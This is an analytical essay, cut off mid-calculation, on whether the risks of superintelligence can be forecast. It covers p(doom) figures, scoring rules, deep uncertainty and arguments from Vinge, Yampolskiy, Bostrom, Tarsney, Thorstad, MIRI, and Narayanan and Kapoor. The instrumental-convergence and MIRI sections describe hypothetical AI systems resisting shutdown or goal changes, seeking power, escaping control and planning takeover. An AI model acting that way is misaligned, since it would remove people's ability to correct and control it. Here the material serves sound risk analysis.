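# Can the Consequences of Superintelligence Be Estimated?

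## What is being estimated, and what a probability of it means

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in a 2014 book, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it. Several companies are trying to build one. Researchers, executives and economists have put numbers on the possible consequences, including the chance that people die out or lose control of their future, the rate of economic growth, and the effect on wages. The best known number is p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

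The term had circulated among AI researchers for years when it reached general news in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it “could kill us all by the end of the decade”. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure of “>10% within the next decade”. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote of “human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)”, possibly within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three posts. Coxon's drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Researchers had left AI companies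 with similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and listed Hubinger's public support as one of the things that made Coxon's resignation different.

### The numbers in circulation

Reporters have collected other people's figures, which span nearly the whole scale. The table draws on Scribner's collection in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the two Axios reports above, and Revell's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (2026).

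| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | “doom”, not specified further | none reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go “really, really badly” | none reported |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | about 20% | “doom”, not specified further | none reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer | 10–20% | varies with the interview | varies |
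| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia | 0% | AI ends the world | 2030 |

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave Scribner's collection no number. He said any number would be a wild guess and called the event “a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust”. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, lists his estimate as below 0.01%.

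Hinton, the most quoted of these people, told CNN in August 2026 that “anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess.” In a BBC interview the day after Hubinger's post, he called 10% “not unreasonable” and added that “nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.” *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column on forecasting, starts from these remarks. However, Hinton also told the BBC that a figure as low as 1% would be foolish, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

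Huang told CBS News that such predictions were irresponsible and had no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, 2026). Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, summarised by 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything but wanted to get across that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Taken that way, the number is a warning, and it matters little whether it is 10% or 20%, though many readers took it for a measurement.

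### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its permanence separates it from other disasters. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered, so Grey and Segerie class it as catastrophic and reserve "existential" for outcomes from which humanity cannot recover. Their examples for AI are extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

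A person who says "doom" may mean all of this or only part. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers considers only extinction by AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, spoke of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This differs from extinction because people can lose control of their future and go on living.

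Hinton has given roughly the same probability for three different events. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems take over. At a conference session, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In the Guardian interview, he gave a 10–20% chance of extinction over the next few decades. These events have the same probability only if nearly every takeover and nearly every catastrophic harm ends in extinction, which few people who work on the subject would accept without an argument.

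Deadlines also change when estimates are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly, but a few lines later has AI destroying humanity "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be a little over 1% a year, or about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the danger is uneven, but readers can't work out his estimate for 2030 from his estimate for 2036. Dates also matter in the disagreement between Huang and Hinton, since someone could consistently hold that AI has almost no chance of ending the world by 2030 and a 15% chance of doing so by 2060.

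Then there is the question of what the speaker assumes. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and asked them to suppose that machines able to do most human professions “will at some point exist”. Only then did they ask about the long-run effect on humanity, with no date attached. A conditional probability of that kind runs higher than an unconditional one, often much higher. If catastrophe can come only through superintelligence, the two are linked by a simple product:

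P(catastrophe by a date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given superintelligence)

Two researchers can report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how likely it is to end badly if it does. One researcher might be sure that it will eventually arrive and give it a 10% chance of ending badly. Another might give it a one in eight chance of arriving and, if it arrives, an 80% chance of ending in disaster. Both would report a p(doom) of 10%, but the second would try hard to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while the first might settle for better safety work.

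An estimate also depends on what it assumes about countermeasures, which speakers rarely state. Christiano did, writing that if people build superintelligence “without more robust alignment”, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then “most people could die”. His forecast is for a world in which nobody fixes the problem. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but his post leaves open whether his 10% allows for somebody finding one. If a warning of 10% frightens governments into acting and the danger passes, the warning was right if it assumed no fix, and perhaps too high if it allowed for one.

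### The consequences short of catastrophe

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". P(doom) covers only the last, and the other four include most of what economists and political scientists study.

Economic growth could speed up if machines take over research as well as production. Wages could rise if human work stays scarce and useful alongside machines, or collapse if machines replace it. Fore (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* that Hinton predicts mass unemployment. Grey and Segerie add that control of the most capable systems could pass to a few companies or states, that AI surveillance could help authoritarian governments control hundreds of millions of people, and that sustained disinformation could leave democracies unable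 to make collective decisions. They also expect large benefits if development goes well, including cures for diseases and an end to poverty.

These outcomes come in degrees. An economy can grow at 2%, 5% or 30% a year, so a forecaster needs to assign probabilities across a range of growth rates, whereas a single probability is enough for extinction. These outcomes also show up in statistics along the way, so someone who predicts in 2026 that wages will fall as a share of income can check the data after a year and revise the forecast. The most extreme political consequences are also existential, because a dictatorship that nobody could remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

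### Probabilities for an event that has never happened

Analysts can estimate an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash by counting flights and crashes. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, which is why Shendruk calls p(doom) “a hunch with a percent sign”. That is a fair description of what statisticians call a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. The usual way to measure it is to ask for a bet. A person who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.1 should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a ticket for extinction, so the question needs a different comparison. Someone whose probability of extinction is 10% considers it as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten without looking.

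Probabilities of this kind are useful. Gowers, for example, notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of everyone alive. The probabilities must also be consistent with one another. Extinction by 2030 should not be given a higher probability than extinction by 2036, nor extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes it. But consistency is a weak test, because estimates with no good basis can pass it too.

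A stronger test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% probability, about 20% of them happen. Calibration applies only to a long series of forecasts, and it is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones.

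Forecasting researchers grade forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common one in 1950. In its simplest form, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

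Both rules are worth using because a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating an honest belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is b and announces p expects a penalty of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The derivative of that with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals b.

In a 2022 tournament, two groups of forecasters gave median probabilities of 3% and 0.38% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The first is about eight times the second, and a government might reasonably spend very different sums depending on which it believed.

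| | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 0.38% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if there is no extinction | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Logarithmic score if there is no extinction | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| Brier score if there is | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.051 |
| Logarithmic score if there is | 3.51 | 5.57 | 2.07 |

If humanity is still here in 2100, the two groups' Brier scores will differ by about 0.0009, too little to show which group had the better judgement. More questions would help in principle. If the groups gave the same pair of forecasts on a series of separate but similar questions, and the catastrophe never happened, it would take 113 questions for the record to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. There are not that many comparable extinction risks to ask about.

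The bottom two rows are worse because nobody would be alive to fill them in. Anyone who scores the forecasts will have survived, and so will find that the lower forecast did better, whether the true chance was 0.38% or it was 30% and people were lucky. Even Huang's 0% can only ever receive a perfect score, although under the logarithmic rule it would incur an infinite penalty if he were wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die. If it came true, nobody would be left to score it. Researchers can instead score the same people on smaller, nearer events and hope that their skill carries over. Predictions of disempowerment are slightly easier to score, since some people might survive to see the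 outcome.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. In his example of risk, champagne producers don't know which bottles will burst, but they know the proportion well enough to treat the losses as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unlike others that there is no group of similar cases from which to work out a proportion. The first superintelligence seems to be a clear case of uncertainty in this sense.

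John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction. In a 1937 article, he wrote of matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, “We simply do not know.” His earlier *Treatise on Probability* (1921) contains an idea that is perhaps more useful here, the weight of evidence behind a probability. The 10% for a black ball rests on full knowledge of the bag's contents. Hubinger's 10% has far less weight, but the percentage alone doesn't show the difference.

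Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event, measurable or not. A minister who licenses a new AI system has in effect bet on its safety at some odds, which is a good reason to state them. But Savage's argument gives no one else a reason to believe the minister's number, since two perfectly consistent people can assign the same event probabilities of 0.01% and 99.99%.

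In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, policy analysts at the RAND Corporation, used the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. All three apply to superintelligence. Christiano expects a machine built on present methods to escape control permanently, while Huang thinks such stories have no basis in science, so they do not share a model. People also disagree about the probabilities, as the table of individual figures shows. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which people are safe and comfortable but machines do every meaningful activity better, and readers will disagree about whether that outcome is bad.

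In an interview reported by Fortune, Hinton said the chance that AI takes control is “very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%”. He thought pretty much all the experts could agree on that, but Yampolskiy's figure is above the range and LeCun's is below it.

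## Theoretical arguments about predicting a mind smarter than ours

There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so a forecaster could instead try to infer what one would do from its nature. The oldest objection is that humans can't predict a mind smarter than any human.

### Arguments that prediction must fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the objection its best-known form. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in building still smarter machines. People can try out "what if" questions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection lets animals adapt. Machines that do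 this faster still would, in his view, make the world as different from the human past as people are from lower animals. People drew their models from that past, so at this point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first, when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

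The last step is the weak one, because even a very large gap in intelligence leaves room for some prediction. In an email debate about Vinge's essay, Finney (1998, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*) gave the example of a butterfly, which flies away from large animals, including humans, some of whom really are trying to catch it. Its model of people is crude but accurate where it matters to the butterfly. Vinge himself made a milder claim in that debate than in his essay, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The economist Robin Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean little more than big changes. Vinge's 1993 essay also makes many predictions, including that competition would defeat any ban on the technology and that attempts to confine a superintelligence would fail.

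Roman Yampolskiy, who gives doom a probability of 99.99%, tried to turn the intuition into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

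The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In a comment below the entry, a reader objects that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That would take impossibly long, but it shows that the second and third steps depend on speed, because someone with the program and unlimited time could make the same decisions without being especially clever.

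The proof also shows only that a person cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes. It would still hold if people could predict 99% of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. He can therefore consistently hold that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions and also be almost certain of the result, but the proof does not support his 99.99% estimate.

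The philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories of history, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of historical development. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a science of history modelled on theoretical physics is impossible. He promised a formal proof of the second premise, published in 1982, which holds that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

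Superintelligence makes Popper's first premise stronger, since history would depend even more on new knowledge if machines produced it in bulk. But Popper limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge can influence, and he left room for predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can also predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society. By this standard, a claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is a prophecy. Paul Christiano's warning about what would follow if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment is conditional, so Popper would allow its form, but nobody has the well-tested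 law needed to connect the condition to the result.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly confident of their outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

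In chess the outcome can be given a number. The Elo system rates players from their results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player can expect 99 points, for example from 98 wins and two draws. The moves are another matter. Suppose a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which would be impressive. The chance of guessing all the moves in a forty-move game is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion.

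The spectator's confidence in the result comes from knowing that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to a win, not from those guesses. Suppose the spectator gives each of Deep Blue's legal moves a probability, and a second program picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. The spectator expects the same thing of both programs on any single turn, but should expect Deep Blue to win the game and the second program to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the spectator missed, while a strange move by the second program is probably a blunder.

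This counters the claim that nothing can be known about a smarter mind. However, the 0.99 depends on Elo ratings, which are calculated from long records of past games. No such record exists for a superintelligence against humanity, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula.

### Whether the conditions hold outside chess

Yudkowsky says his confidence about reaching the airport depends on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there and knowing the city. In chess, a forecaster also knows the rules, which determine what either player can do.

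A superintelligence's goal may be the hardest of these to know. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, predicts human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's. But MIRI does not claim to know what such a machine would want. Developers "grow" modern systems through training and can't tell from the result what goals the systems have. MIRI compares guessing the goal to predicting, before humans evolved, that they would prefer frozen ice cream to melted and enjoy slapstick comedy. Nick Bostrom was more hopeful in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He reasoned that because people will create the superintelligence, a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and predict a world arranged to suit one of them. That works only if the creators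 can give the machine the values they choose, which MIRI doubts.

Even knowing a superintelligence's goal might not be enough to predict its effects on people. In chess, the goal is to defeat the opponent, so anyone who can predict that a player will succeed can also predict what will happen to the opponent. For most other goals, the effects on people are side effects. For example, someone can predict that a driver will reach the airport without being able to predict whether the driver will hit a cyclist on the way.

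People also know the rules of the world less completely than the rules of chess. They know a good deal of physics, but much less about psychology or biology, where a smarter agent might find options they have missed. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong version of this problem, in which an agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but couldn't tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool it too. A careful human can always draw at tic-tac-toe, but a program that plays the game runs on a physical computer. If it could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, knowing the rules of tic-tac-toe wouldn't help the human. Blocking every route to disaster that people can think of should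 therefore give a forecaster only limited reassurance.

A superintelligent system is competent by definition, but it may not pursue one goal consistently the way Deep Blue does. It could answer questions brilliantly and otherwise do nothing. However, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that developers already build language models into larger systems that plan and act towards an objective, and that systems able to replace human labour would be enormously valuable. Superintelligent systems will probably pursue goals consistently because companies want systems that do.

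### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to predict what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goal. Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things make success more likely for agents with very different goals and in very different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is the simplest example, since a machine can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Money, materials, information and greater intelligence help with almost any goal. Tarsney groups most of these under the heading of power.

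MIRI argues that a machine indifferent to people could still take the land, energy and matter they depend on, or remove them because they might build a rival machine. It compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. If MIRI is right, a forecaster can predict conflict without knowing the machine's ultimate goals.

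The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Bostrom's argument moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help agents achieve most goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

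Only the last would support a forecast of existential catastrophe, and the usual arguments mostly support the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To cause such a catastrophe, a machine would need to lack these restraints almost entirely. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

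Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. The AI researcher Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours to test drugs. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, and it refused on moral grounds. MIRI's reply to this kind of evidence is that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing human values. That seems right about the GPT-4o exchange, which tested the model's answer to a hypothetical question rather than its conduct. But the reply doesn't address Thorstad's main point, that someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that the restraints will be missing.

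Tarsney, who answered an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, defends part of the thesis mathematically. He assumes that an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, and he represents ignorance about its goals by assigning its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A toy example shows why power matters to such an agent. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose any of nine others. The agent's favourite outcome is behind the second door nine times in ten, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can still predict that it will probably choose the door that keeps more options open.

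But suppose each door leads to two outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. Neither door gives more power than the other, so the observer can again only guess which one the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis yields no prediction. It becomes more useful when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that makes almost every outcome available is better than almost any alternative. This is worrying because a superintelligence is the agent most likely to have such a chance.

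Even so, the nine-in-ten figure assumes that goals are drawn at random, so it doesn't estimate the danger. Developers train systems towards goals they want, with uncertain success. MIRI warns against treating unknown outcomes as equally likely, since a person who buys a lottery ticket may win or lose but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. On this view, most possible goals would be bad for humanity. The warning is fair, but the odds of a bad outcome depend on how training selects a goal, and nobody knows how it does that.

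*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the pure maximiser of the convergence argument can't exist. Heylighen reasons that any agent in the open world faces more possible combinations of events than any physical computer could evaluate, so to act intelligently it needs values to pick out what is relevant, and that language models absorb theirs from human writing. This is a good objection to taking Tarsney's idealised agent literally. But people can't evaluate every outcome either, and some of them pursue power very effectively with only a rough sense that it will be useful.

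### How far intelligence yields power

An agent that seeks power may fail to get it. A Lawfare review lists whether it would succeed among the questions left open by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think that the word "intelligence" obscures the problem. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans owe their power more to technology than to biology. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. They will also have AI to help them, so AI should be compared with people using AI. Chess is a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider irrelevant in most areas of life.

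Their other argument is that trained people already perform close to the limit in some tasks, because the remaining error is due to chance and can't be reduced. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The Brier score shows what irreducible error means for forecasting. If the true chance of an event is *b* and a forecaster announces *p*, the expected penalty is

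b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

Only the second term depends on skill. Suppose the best obtainable evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21, and a good human who says 65% expects 0.2125, a difference of only 0.0025. But what evidence is obtainable depends on the forecaster. If a machine could gather and analyze enough evidence to be 95% sure of the winner, its expected penalty would fall to 0.0475. The disagreement is about how much of the 0.21 is chance and how much is human ignorance, which theory can't settle.

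MIRI expects the decisive advantage to come from technology, which a machine could develop even if it forecast elections no better than people do. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI argues that their technology would let them defeat present-day humanity, as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

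MIRI admits that physical tests would slow this down. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine for thinking and one for tests. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking takes about eight hours but the tests still take a year, so the project finishes only ten times sooner. MIRI answers that a fast thinker would run many cheap simulations and few expensive trials, as designers of space probes do. If planning removed nine-tenths of the testing, the project would take about five weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect less from planning, because much valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop through practice on real roads, while the program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours.

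Chess also offers some evidence about resources, since a weaker player with more pieces can beat a stronger one. The online post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur's games against a handicapped Stockfish. The amateur won easily when Stockfish started without its queen, and split two games when it started without two bishops. A commenter on the post adds that in an uncertain world, an advantage in intelligence may count only on average, over a long time. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to do better at forecasting the weather a year from now.

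Speed and number matter because they allow many attempts. A side with a 55% chance of winning each contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. MIRI accordingly expects a superintelligence to prepare many routes to takeover, only one of which has to work. Those attempts might not be independent, though, since one failure would put people on guard. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Problem* also objected that MIRI's case depends on AI improving very fast. If AI improved more slowly, people would have more time to notice failures and respond.

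### What theory can supply

Physics gives the firmest constraints. In another reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics exclude. For example, a superintelligence should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Large-scale behaviour can also be easier to predict than the details. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some processes whose individual steps can be predicted only by running them become predictable at a coarser level of description. A forecaster of superintelligence might similarly hope to predict reliably, for example, who will control most resources without predicting how they will gain control.

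Theory also predicts the direction of some effects. Other things equal, an agent with more actions to choose from gets more of what it wants, and a machine with a real chance of near-total control has more reason to seek it than one without. To turn such statements into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how often training produces goals that conflict with human survival, and how much control a given advantage in thinking can win. None of the arguments above provides either quantity. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome but have not tried to assign it a probability. Even after proving his theorems, Tarsney writes that he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

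## The argument that the estimates have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately avoid giving probabilities. They explained why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a year before *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that governments should ignore every published estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them, but they object to using them in public policy.

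### The argument step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do must give them a reason. If the reason is a probability, the forecaster who supplied it must be able to explain it. The two had in mind proposals to restrict the release of freely downloadable AI models, which would disadvantage everyone who benefits from such models. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic: induction, deduction and subjective judgement.

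Induction uses past cases to estimate how likely an event is. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and for car accidents the choice might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so someone forecasting a Greek exit had to decide whether it most resembled a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI is far harder still. People have compared it with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but they think neither is evidence of whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

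Deduction works from a model of how events come about. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Researchers can take a similar approach to asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and the quality of government, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Some researchers assume that a machine with human abilities needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption might help them predict when such a machine will arrive, but not whether people could control it.

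A reader of the essay added that AI risk has no clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that people do nothing, but without human action there would be no AI. Companies also make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. It is therefore hard to say what "doing nothing about the risk" would mean, or to estimate how much any policy would reduce that risk.

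That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as induction or deduction with the reasoning unstated. Experienced people often can't put their reasons into words, but without past cases or a good model they have little to reason from. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Such figures can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI. When researchers gave them examples of rare events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median was one in 30 million.

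A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record counts only for similar questions. A good record on elections, for example, wouldn't persuade people to prepare for aliens to land within a year. Because outcomes can take a long time to arrive, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. But where evidence is scarce, forecasters may score best by staying close to the last published median.

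In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) describes adopting the aggregate forecast on most questions about the future without much further thought, but looking for one on existential risk and finding none that seemed reliable.

### Whether a record can expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on statistical grounds that no realistic record could reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each answer a long series of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives an event with a one-in-a-million chance a probability of 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would have to answer around a hundred million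 questions (10^8) under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion (10^12) under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

In their argument, ε is G's floor, here 0.01. F and G behave differently only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below the floor. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so its average over all questions is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Each forecaster's score varies from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to exceed this error, N must be of order 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

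But this assumes that F and G answer different questions. F may happen to be asked about many events as uncertain as a coin toss while G gets near-certainties, and that luck takes a huge number of questions to even out. Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by asking everyone the same questions. F and G then give the same answer whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so those questions don't affect the difference between their scores.

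Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate this case. The calculation that follows keeps everything else in their example the same. Take a shared question whose true probability p is below ε. If the event happens, F's logarithmic penalty is larger than G's by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't, F's penalty is smaller by about ε − p. F's expected advantage on the question is then roughly

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

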